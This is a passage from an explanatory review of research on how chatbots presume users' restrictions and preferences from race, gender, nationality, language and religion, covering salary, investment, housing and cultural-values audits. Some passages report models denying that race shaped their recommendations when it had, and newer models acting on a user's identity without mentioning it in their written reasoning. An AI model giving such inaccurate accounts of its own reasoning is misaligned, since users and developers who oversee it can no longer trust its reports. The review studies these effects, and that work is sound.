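Race also affects more serious recommendations from consumer chatbots. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simulated users asked which American universities to consider, or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation they volunteered with, or wrote in a dialect associated with one. The researchers then used US government statistics to find the share of people at each recommended university or in each recommended neighbourhood who were of the user's race.

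Recommendations changed most when users stated their race, except for White users, whose recommendations hardly changed. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. A user who says "keep in mind, I am Black" is arguably asking the model to consider race, but someone who mentions volunteering has not asked for that and may not belong to the group associated with it.

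The recommendations could also lack variety. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested housed only 7.8% of the three cities' Black population, compared with over half for those that Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested. Llama's suggestions varied little for any group, and least for Black users.

Racial shares cannot show whether a model presumed that a user wanted to live among people of the same race or was restricted, for example by having too little money to live elsewhere. In the descriptions that came with the recommendations, the models stressed lenient admissions more to Hispanic applicants and part-time work more to Black ones, even when only dialect differed and all the applicants had the same concern about cost and similar test scores. That looks more like presuming limits on grades and money than presuming tastes, but the evidence is thin because it rests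 on which words were most typical of the answers to each group.

Kantharuban and colleagues also asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's answer, and to users who gave no identity cue.

| Model | Model said race had an influence | Model did not say so | No identity cue |
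|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

When a user who wasn't White had stated their race, the models usually admitted that it had influenced their recommendations. When the user had only hinted at it, they admitted this at most 7.7% of the time. On average, the denials were wrong, because the recommendations still differed from those given without a cue. The difference was only a few percentage points, so many individual denials may have been true. But a model's answer about whether race influenced its recommendations is new text, not a record of how it produced them, so a user can't rely on it in either case.

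Users who gave no cue about their identity received recommendations much like those for White users, so leaving identity out doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Holmov and colleagues found a similar default in their small models, whose average internal representation of a user was a middle-income European man, although the models' confidence in most of these attributes was low.

### When users depart from the stereotype

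The clearest evidence about real people comes from Zaman and Garimella, who collected the chat histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They knew each user's gender, age and country, and had Llama 3.3 70B guess all three after removing messages in which people described themselves. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a person's messages was often enough to guess gender and country.

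Most of the errors involved people who didn't fit a stereotype. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also missed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Four assumptions recurred in a sample of 600 of the model's explanations: technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Westerner, fluent English suggested an American, and contemporary interests suggested a young person. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its guess, but the errors fit these assumptions.

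Zaman and Garimella compared the chats of 212 of the Indian users with their Google and YouTube histories. Gender was about equally easy to guess from chats (0.88) and from Google searches (0.90). These scores look less impressive because 174 of the 212 were men, so always answering "man" would score about 0.74. Religion was easier to guess from YouTube searches (0.83) than from chats (0.71). An assistant with access to someone's searches might therefore guess their religion more accurately and have more opportunity to presume a restriction from it.

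Wrong guesses of this kind can lead to either error. If a woman asks about Linux, a model may take her for a man and not presume a restriction that it would presume of women. But it may also leave out a warning that matters to her, and if it takes a Pakistani user for an American, its advice may overlook Pakistani law. The women it correctly identifies may be mostly those whose conversations fit its stereotype. The experiment did not test any of this, because it measured guesses, not advice. It also made the model choose between "male" and "female", which an assistant in ordinary use need not do.

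### Evidence from larger models

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal numbers of the leading commercial models, but the companies can. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used on its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. One model describes the internal numbers in words, and another turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model recover the original numbers. Some descriptions included traits of the user that could be inferred from the conversation, such as gender or occupation.

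An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. In one conversation, the idea appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the fault to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This independent evidence from the training data is important because the method that produced the descriptions can invent details. The case shows that a large model can act on a guess about a user's background based on very weak evidence, but it doesn't show how often a released model does so.

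Larger models can also respond to a user's identity without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models a user's name and email address. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence in the predictions they had just made about their own behaviour. The newest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their written reasoning, compared with 30% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The changes in behaviour were mostly small, and they were responses to a well-known person rather than to a gender or religion. Even so, a developer who checked only a model's written reasoning for presumed restrictions could easily miss them.

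*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job and a hobby, and asked them to write something personal, for example a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. Another model judged every claim about the person. Depending on the model that wrote them, it rated 35% to 49% of the claims as lacking adequate support in the three facts. On average, about 10% of all claims relied on a stereotype and 31% were made up.

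Some of the unsupported claims result from the tasks themselves. Describing an apartment from three facts requires inventing details, while giving advice about two job offers requires much less invention. The rate of unsupported claims ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. The test also counted unsupported claims of any kind, not only presumed restrictions. But it does show that newer and larger models still fill gaps in the information they have about a user, partly by relying on stereotypes.

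### What memory and custom instructions change

A guess that lasts for one conversation does limited damage, but many assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next. They use custom instructions, in which users write what the assistant should know about them, or memories that the system saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of volunteers, mostly in Europe and the United States. They judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of all the entries, and 7% contained information in the categories that European law treats as especially sensitive, which include health and religion.

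Memory can be useful when it holds a circumstance the user has stated. If Fatima has said that her parents support the move, she needn't repeat it every time she asks about work. But an entry that records only that she is a Muslim woman puts an identity cue at the start of every later conversation.

Stored information also affects answers on other subjects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used either custom instructions or saved memories to give ChatGPT a user's views on four issues, including abortion and gun rights, without naming a party. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other topics. Both methods shifted the answers towards the politics that the views suggested. The conservative user got more about the economy and local matters, and the liberal user got more about democracy and global matters. This was a small qualitative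 study of GPT-4o, and it measured presumed opinions. It suggests that filling in the custom instructions doesn't prevent inference, because the model can draw further conclusions from what the user writes there.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about emotions, with and without a user profile in memory. The profile significantly changed the results of 11 models, and nearly always made their answers less accurate. The models' emotional guidance also differed between demographic groups. Models that reasoned before answering showed less bias than their standard versions.

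Guesses can also accumulate. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, twelve models updated a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred traits at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of the earlier ones. The pilot used only two invented users, and the researchers told the models to preserve what they had already recorded, so ordinary assistants may revise more. If they don't, a model could treat a restriction it presumed in one conversation as an established fact about the user in the next.

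A user can correct such an entry if she can find it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, found that users often cannot. The memory that ChatGPT, Claude and the companion app Replika displayed to users covered between 25% and 40% of the personal attributes in the test, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Asking specific questions revealed more, but Fatima would have to suspect that an assistant had recorded something about her family before she thought to ask.

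## Does career and money advice change when only the user's gender changes?

In most audits that change only the user's gender, language models advise women to ask for less pay than men in the same position, or to invest a little more cautiously. The size of the difference varies greatly between models, and it can shrink or disappear when users say more about themselves. Most of this research measured what models presumed users' priorities were, or how a recommended figure such as a salary changed. Only a few results come close to showing that a model presumed a user was restricted.

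### Negotiating a job offer

The most detailed evidence on careers comes from two experiments by Born and colleagues. In the first, they based the requests on what managers had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The simulated user worked in marketing, IT or consulting, was 35 or 45 years old, and stated their gender. Across 6,000 open-ended requests, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 higher for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

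The second experiment tested predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All the names were stereotypically White, so race would not affect the comparison. Every model recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude.

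The pooled gap across the four models was $5,820. Born and colleagues warn against relying on this number because it depends on how much weight each model gets, and a rough calculation supports them. Each model received the same number of requests, so the pooled figure should be close to a plain average of the four gaps. The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini would then total only about $5,800, so both would be well below the average. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500.

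The models also suggested a wider salary range for men. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's was $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as the models encouraging men to negotiate more flexibly, though a higher target may simply come with a wider range.

### What the models told women and men to ask for

The advice covered more than salary. In the first experiment, the researchers extracted about 139,000 mentions of things to negotiate and sorted them by type. Standard items, such as health and retirement benefits, came up about equally often for women and men. But advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

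When the models recommended childcare support, the user was a woman 80% of the time. The 80% is not the share of women who got this recommendation, and most women may not have received it.

In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 fixed terms, and the researchers expressed the gender differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means a term tended to rank higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means it tended to rank higher for men. Remote or hybrid work had the largest ratio, at 2.32, followed by parental leave at 2.26 and flexible hours at 1.61. Relocation assistance was at 0.63 and stock options at 0.61. If a term had an even chance of ranking high for a man, a ratio of 2.32 would raise that chance to 70% for a woman, and a ratio of 0.63 would lower it to 39%.

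Of the 25 terms, 10 ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Wellness programmes showed no significant difference, although mentions of mental health support and wellness had gone mostly to women in the first experiment.

The researchers then checked whether these differences followed traditional ideas about family roles. They asked 500 American adults to rate each term on a scale from −10, for something associated with the family's breadwinner, to +10, for something associated with its main caregiver. This gives two orderings of the 25 terms, one by the human ratings and one by how much more importance the models gave the term for men than for women. Spearman's rank correlation compares such orderings. If no terms are tied, it is

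$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of terms and $d_i$ is the difference between a term's positions in the two orderings. It equals 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was −0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to −0.45. The more strongly people associated a term with caregivers, the more the models tended to favour it for women over men.

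The correlation of −0.71 is strong, but it concerns only the order of the terms. It would be the same if every difference between women and men were a tenth as large. Born and colleagues describe many of the individual differences as modest.

None of the requests mentioned children, care duties or preferences, so the models relied on gender alone when they gave women priorities that would suit someone with care duties. The rankings don't show whether the models presumed that women want different things or that women are restricted. They may have presumed neither, since "relocation" may appear more often near men's names in the training text. Even if the priorities match what women want on average, a particular woman may want something else.

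The experiments also didn't measure how the advice affects people, because no real user received any. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that expectations before a negotiation influence its outcome, which makes an effect plausible. Nobody has yet tested whether women who read this advice ask for less.

### Smaller differences in salary advice

An earlier audit of salary advice found a much smaller gap. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 98,800 requests to each of four versions of ChatGPT that are now old. The user was a recent graduate who stated their pronouns and was negotiating the salary for a job at Google. All four versions recommended a higher salary for "he" than for "she", but by only about $1,000, or 1% of the salary.

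Other details changed the recommendation far more than gender did. Compared with giving no degree subject, a degree in computer science raised the recommendation by about $6,000 and one in history lowered it by about $12,600. Switching from the later of two GPT-3.5 versions to GPT-4o raised it by about $30,000. When the employer, rather than the graduate, asked for advice, GPT-4 Turbo recommended almost the same offer for "he" and "she". Born and colleagues asked about experienced managers and used different prompts, so comparing their results with these does not show that models have become more biased since then.

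In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models what starting salary a specialist in Denver should request, with the user stating their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They made 400 comparisons between users who differed in one of these traits, such as a man and a woman or a migrant and a refugee, and 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men. Each comparison used only 30 answers per user, so smaller differences could have gone undetected in the other 289.

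The same researchers also gave the models a standard knowledge test, telling them to answer as a woman, a man or some other kind of person. Only two of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A developer who looked only at test scores would have missed the differences in salary advice. Those differences also seemed to add up across traits. When the researchers compared a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee", the man received significantly higher salary recommendations in 35 of 40 cases. Few users would state all these details in one message, but an assistant with a memory feature could collect them over time.

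### Investment advice that leaves options out

Answers to open questions about money can show whether a model leaves an option out, which a ranking of fixed terms can't. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) collected 2,400 answers from GPT-4 to users who were all 30 and had $150,000 to invest. The users didn't state their gender. Half had jobs that GPT-4 listed as stereotypically feminine, such as nurse, and half had stereotypically masculine jobs with the same income, such as web developer.

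GPT-4 suggested starting or investing in a business in 61% of answers to people in masculine jobs, but in only 29% for people in feminine jobs. For speculative investments, such as cryptocurrency, the figures were 49% and 21%. GPT-4 more often suggested that people in feminine jobs pay off debt or consult a financial adviser. The total number of suggestions was about the same for both groups, so GPT-4 had replaced some suggestions with others.

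A nurse may get different advice from a web developer because the jobs differ, not because most nurses are women. Etgar and colleagues therefore collected another 1,600 answers for male and female nurses and web developers. The table gives the percentage-point differences in how often each suggestion appeared. A positive number means that the suggestion appeared more often for web developers than for nurses, or for men than for women.

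| Suggestion | Web developer minus nurse, gender not stated | Man minus woman, gender stated | Web developer minus nurse, gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or invest in a business | 33.8 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Speculative investments | 48.8 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| Pay off debt | −10.0 | −5.5 | −5.8 |
| Consult a financial adviser | −21.8 | −10.3 | −6.2 |
| Insurance and health investments | −26.3 | −1.9 | −15.4 |

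Most of the difference in insurance and health investments came from the job, and the part due to gender was not significant. The gap in the business suggestion is more troubling, because women were 13.6 percentage points less likely to see it than men with the same jobs, age, income and savings. This is closer to giving women fewer options than anything in the salary audits, though it doesn't show why GPT-4 left the option out.

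If GPT-4's advice was based on an assumption about what men and women want, that assumption looks doubtful. Etgar and colleagues asked 296 Americans which of the 12 types of suggestion they would consider if they had $150,000 to invest. Men were more willing to buy stocks and bonds and to diversify, and women were more willing to pay off debt. The survey found no gender difference for starting a business or for speculative investments, the two suggestions with the largest gaps in favour of masculine jobs. A survey of this size could miss a small difference in preferences, but probably not one large enough to explain a twofold gap in advice.

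The paper also describes the advice to people in feminine jobs as more patronising and simplified. This claim is weak because it relies on tiny differences, including an average length of 182 words instead of 178.

Human advisers treat women and men differently too. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025) examined 27,000 meetings at a large German bank and found that advisers gave women more self-serving advice, while men were more likely to get rebates on sales fees. Surveys of clients and advisers suggest that the advisers used gender as a rough guide to how much a client knew about finance. If so, they were presuming that women knew less, which is different from presuming what women want or are restricted from doing.

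### A small but persistent gap in newer models

The differences in stock market advice are smaller. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, asked 33 widely used models the same investment question twice, changing only "man" to "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into stock funds. The gap appeared in models from five companies, both older and newer.

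In real use, advice may also differ because women and men ask different questions. To separate the two effects, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender, then sent them to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into figures.

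Labeling the user a "woman" lowered the recommended share of stock funds by 0.54 percentage points, regardless of who had written the request. Requests written by women lowered it by 0.96 points, regardless of the label. Women wrote more about debt and safe savings, and men wrote more about stocks. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from what people asked and one third from GPT-5.2's response to their gender. Neither effect was significant for the recommended share of income to save.

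When a woman asks about debt and gets a cautious answer, the advice is based on something she wrote. That should be judged differently from a more cautious answer given only because the user is labeled a woman.

The gender label changed the recommended share of stocks by half a percentage point, too little for any user to notice. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 an identical request five times, the share typically varied by 6.5 points, about twelve times as much. Over many requests, though, random variation tends to cancel out, leaving the consistent tilt. In simulations of people who followed the advice throughout their working lives, women's requests led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than men's. Most of that gap probably reflects what women wrote, so the model isn't to blame for all of it.

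### When users say more about themselves

Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap shrank, but did not disappear, when the request contained more information about the investor. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), an audit from Bond University in Australia, gave the models even more information. Every request stated the user's risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, along with gender and four other traits. The model had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. The researchers gave 1,000 such profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each.

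Portfolio choices depended mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon. Gender had no detectable effect for GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7, the odds of a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for women as for men, which is the opposite direction from the other audits.

This is the best evidence that the usual gap can disappear, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The experiment could reliably detect an effect in GPT 5.5 only if it changed the odds by about half. The three portfolios were also 30 points apart, so a tilt of one or two points would rarely have moved a user from one portfolio to another. Few people describe their finances so completely when they ask for advice.

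Even so, the findings of the investment audits are compatible, because a model has less reason to rely on an assumption about women when a user has stated how much risk she wants to take. Fatima could do the equivalent by mentioning that she is free to move and wants the better salary.

Stating the relevant fact doesn't always work. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked Llama and Gemma models to recommend university programmes. The models steered men towards engineering and women towards social policy, and women still received many social policy suggestions when the request emphasised a strong background in engineering. The study measured changes in recommendations, which could reflect a presumed interest as easily as a presumed barrier. Still, the result suggests that models don't always give a stated circumstance more weight than a stereotype.

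### Presuming that women have less money

A model that presumes a woman is poorer than she is may leave out options she can afford. There is a hint of this in the answers that Etgar and colleagues collected from GPT-4. It gave people in feminine jobs much the same mix of advice as people on low incomes, with more about debt and financial advisers and less about businesses and speculative investments. Yet the feminine and masculine jobs had equal incomes, and every user had $150,000.

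Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, measured the presumption directly. The audit collected 31,734 GPT-4o answers to invented Indian users, whose profiles gave traits such as gender, age, education, caste and employment but no sums of money. GPT-4o had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings as well as give advice. By Mahajan's main figure, it estimated that men had 60% more than comparable women before following any advice, but the averages in the paper's table give a gap nearer 48%.

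GPT-4o also steered women more often towards cautious saving, community support, basic financial literacy and working from home, and men more often towards investing, professional networks and starting businesses.

These estimates don't prove that GPT-4o's ordinary advice depends on a guess about money, because the request required it to give a number. They also partly match real patterns, since Indian surveys show higher wealth and income among some of the same groups. Mahajan reports that the gap after advice fell to 7.9% when profiles named the user's district, but the averages in the table still show men ahead by about 47%, so it is unclear whether knowing where a user lives narrows the gap.

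GPT-4o's suggestion that the women work from home is the result in these audits most like the reply that kept Fatima close to her family. GPT-4o may have presumed that the women were not allowed to work elsewhere, that they had children to look after, or that they preferred to stay at home. Mahajan's audit did not test which. The advice would be over-attribution if a woman with ample savings and nobody to stop her received it because of a presumed restriction.

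## What do models presume from nationality, culture or religion?

All the women in Mahajan's audit were Indian, so the audit can't show whether GPT-4o would also have steered a German or Nigerian woman towards working from home. Other researchers have varied a user's country, name, language or religion, and found that each can change what a model writes. Without such a cue, models tend to favour personal independence rather than presume that a user is restricted. When users name their country, models often give more weight to family and community in their advice. Research on religion has mostly measured tone, doctrine and associations with violence, so it reveals little about whether models presume restrictions.

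### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job opportunity abroad. For each of nine countries, the models received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the tenth country, the United States, they received only an English version that named no country. The models gave 840 replies in total.

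Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, judged each reply on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist, with family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, with the user's own choice first). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and compared the result with local answers to a related question in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of what people believe. For the dilemmas about marriage, the question was about divorce. If $x$ is a country's average answer, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the ends of the answer scale, the country's survey score is

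$$w = 1 + 4 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The gap is the reply's score minus $w$. A positive gap means that the advice was more individualist than local values.

The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Among the countries, Nigeria had the largest gap at +1.85, while India's was +0.82 and Germany's +0.68.

The dilemma about the wife's career had the largest gap towards independence of the ten, at +1.85. If models routinely presumed that women in conservative societies were restricted, that would probably have shown up here. The dilemma about an arranged marriage came next, at +1.78. When a user wanted to challenge a manager's decision, the gap was −0.26, because the models tended to recommend deference.

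Advice that favours independence is mostly the opposite of over-attribution, but it can still be reckless. Encouraging a wife to keep her job isn't enough if her husband might turn violent, and the score doesn't show whether a reply addressed that danger.

The audit also can't show how often models invent family pressure. Eight of the ten dilemmas already mention pressure or disapproval from relatives or the community, so a reply that discusses the family is responding to something the dilemma states. Fatima's message about two job offers doesn't mention family.

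### When users name their country

Naming a country generally moved the advice towards the collectivist end of the scale. The table gives the average scores for the nine countries alongside each country's overall survey score. The plain English version, which named no country, scored 4.23.

| Country | Survey score | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
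|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| India | 2.08 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 2.55 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 2.73 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 2.98 | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Mexico | 3.32 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Germany | 3.38 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Japan | 4.07 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |

Jeripity Venkata measured the shift as the difference in average scores between the English replies with and without a country, divided by the standard deviation. The result was −1.21 for Gemini, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude. Claude's 95% confidence interval ran from −1.35 to 0.13, so its shift could be due to chance.

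The baseline for these comparisons is weak, with only ten replies per model. The audit also told the judges every user's country, including that the baseline users were American, which could have affected how they scored the replies.

The Nigerian prompts allow a partial check on whether the judges' scores depend on the nationality they are told. These prompts were in English, so the version that didn't name a country was the same as the American one. The judges gave the replies to that version 4.17 when told that the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told that the user was American. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt lowered the score to about 3.78, so most of the drop seems to come from the advice itself.

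India stands out more than the average gaps suggest. Replies to Indian users scored about 3.0, far below those for any other country, but they still count as too individualist because India's survey score is even lower. That national score is irrelevant to an Indian woman whose parents would gladly see her take a job abroad. She would still get advice that gives more weight to the group than someone who named no country would get.

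The scores don't show what the models presumed about her. In the dilemma about the job abroad, the user has already written that the community considers it the eldest child's duty to stay. A model told that the user is Indian might presume that defying the community has worse consequences in India, which is a presumption about how strong the restriction is. It might also presume that Indians care more about family, which is a presumption about what the user wants. Either presumption could lower the score. The audit didn't count replies that left out the job abroad.

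The language of the prompt made less difference once the country was known. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. With three models tested, differences this small could easily be noise.

### Japan and the trouble with survey averages

Japan was the only country whose users received advice more collectivist than local values, with an average gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. The gap is poor evidence for that explanation, though it may be right.

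The formula above gives a country a score of exactly 1 or 5 only if everyone surveyed there gives the same extreme answer. This is almost impossible in a national survey, yet seven of the paper's 50 survey scores are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The paper probably rescaled the scores from the lowest-scoring country to the highest, instead of from one end of the answer scale to the other. If so, a survey score of 5 means "the most individualist country in the comparison", while a judge's 5 means "strongly individualist advice", so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful distance.

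Japan has a survey score of 5.00 on divorce and on religion, which together cover four of the ten dilemmas. On those four, any reply that scored below 5 counted as too collectivist. When Jeripity Venkata left out the dilemmas about marriage and gender, the gap grew to −0.48, but two dilemmas with a survey score of 5.00 remained. Nigeria's scores on the same two questions are 1.00 and 1.09, so almost any reply counted as too individualist.

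The table's scores for Japan are better evidence of a stereotype, because they don't depend on the rescaling. Naming Japan in an English prompt lowered the score from 4.23 to 3.50, as much as naming China did. Yet Japan scored well above China in the survey, and above the United States. If the models' scores had matched the survey, naming Japan should have raised the score.

Another weakness is that both judges were language models, which may share the biases of the models they judged. Their scores had a correlation of 0.575, so each judge's scores explained only about a third of the variation in the other's. There were also few prompts, and they were machine-translated.

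Even a perfect survey score would not measure over-attribution, because surveys record what people in a country approve of on average, not what a particular user's relatives would do. For example, if a Nigerian woman's parents have offered to pay for her move, her neighbours' disapproval of divorce does not make her more restricted.

### The default without a country

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) also supports the finding that models lean towards independence when they know nothing about a user. It gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible answers. Each answer fitted the values of one group of countries, without naming the group. The models chose the Nordic answer in 20.2% of cases and the Middle Eastern and North African answer in 5.8%, compared with the 10% expected for each by chance.

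Sub-Saharan African answers got 11.5%, slightly more than those for English-speaking countries, so Western answers didn't simply beat all others. Another language model wrote the answers from descriptions of each culture, so some may have been caricatures that a sensible adviser would avoid. The dilemmas didn't include a user's identity, so the test measures a model's default, not what it presumes about a particular person.

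Naming a culture doesn't reliably correct that default. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared older GPT models' answers to questions about values with those of people in many countries. Telling the model which culture to answer for usually brought its answers closer to those people's, but for 19% to 29% of countries and territories it didn't help or made the match worse. A user who adds "I am from Egypt" to get more relevant advice may get advice based on a less accurate idea of Egypt.

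### Names and languages as cues

Many people give their name when they make a request, though most don't begin by naming their country. Pawar and colleagues chose 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They began each conversation with "My name is" and one of these names, then asked for suggestions about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. A judge model checked whether the main suggestion in each reply came from a particular culture, and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

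Names had the greatest effect on questions about clothing, where the average rate of culturally specific replies rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one. For questions about traditions, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. Japanese, Korean and Indian names had some of the strongest effects. In the four main models, names used in several countries led to fewer culturally specific replies (4%) than names used in a single country (7%). When the name was Mohammed, for example, 6.9% of replies favoured Moroccan suggestions and 5% favoured Egyptian ones.

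On these figures, a first name alone usually doesn't change the main suggestion. This is somewhat reassuring for Fatima, whose name is also common in several countries. But even a small rate can affect many people, and a name might affect answers about leaving home differently from answers about dinner. Pawar and colleagues also treated each country as a single culture, and they measured presumptions about culture, not about religion or restrictions.

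An audit that tests only names could miss an effect that appears when users state their nationality. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six common ways of conveying a user's identity, including names and outright statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues generally pushed the models in similar directions, but the differences between cues were large enough to change conclusions about bias.

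The language of a request is also a cue. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. They translated the questions into 12 other languages and had eight models answer in each language. They also gave the models the original English questions with an instruction to answer as a native speaker of a language such as Korean.

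In a separate task, the models had to choose one of three responses to each problem: confronting the other person, withdrawing, or redirecting the conflict, for instance through a mediator or a compromise.

| Recommended response | Plain English | English, answering as a native speaker | Question and answer in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
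| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The circumstances were the same in every version, so the language, or details lost in translation, made the model rank confrontation first less often. A woman who asks in Korean how to deal with her boss may therefore be slightly less likely to be told to confront him than if she had asked in English. The change could reflect a presumption that confrontation has bad consequences in Korea, or the style of Korean advice in the training text.

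Telling the model to act as a native speaker didn't reproduce the effect of the language. It made the advice warmer in tone, with more words about friendship and support, but less concrete and less helpful for planning what to do. Two wordings of the instruction had broadly the same effect. This matters for studying how models treat Korean users, because telling a model to act as a Korean is easy but gives different results, and it assigns the identity to the adviser, not to the person asking. Won and Hu didn't ask native speakers to rate the advice, so their results can't show which version suits Korean users better.

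### Religion in ordinary advice

When a user doesn't mention religion, models rarely bring it up. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and forgiveness. About 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The rate for everyday questions in general could be different, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 for which the models' answers differed most from what Americans said they would expect.

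Still, the result makes it less likely that models presume religious restrictions without any cue. It also suggests that advice can leave out options even when the model hasn't presumed a restriction. For example, a grieving user who would find comfort in talking to an imam or a priest may hear only about therapists.

Models often use religious language when a request states someone's religion. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 emails from a financial adviser to a client about shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. When neither had a stated religion, the emails never mentioned one. When only the adviser did, the emails used the adviser's religious language in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, topic and model.

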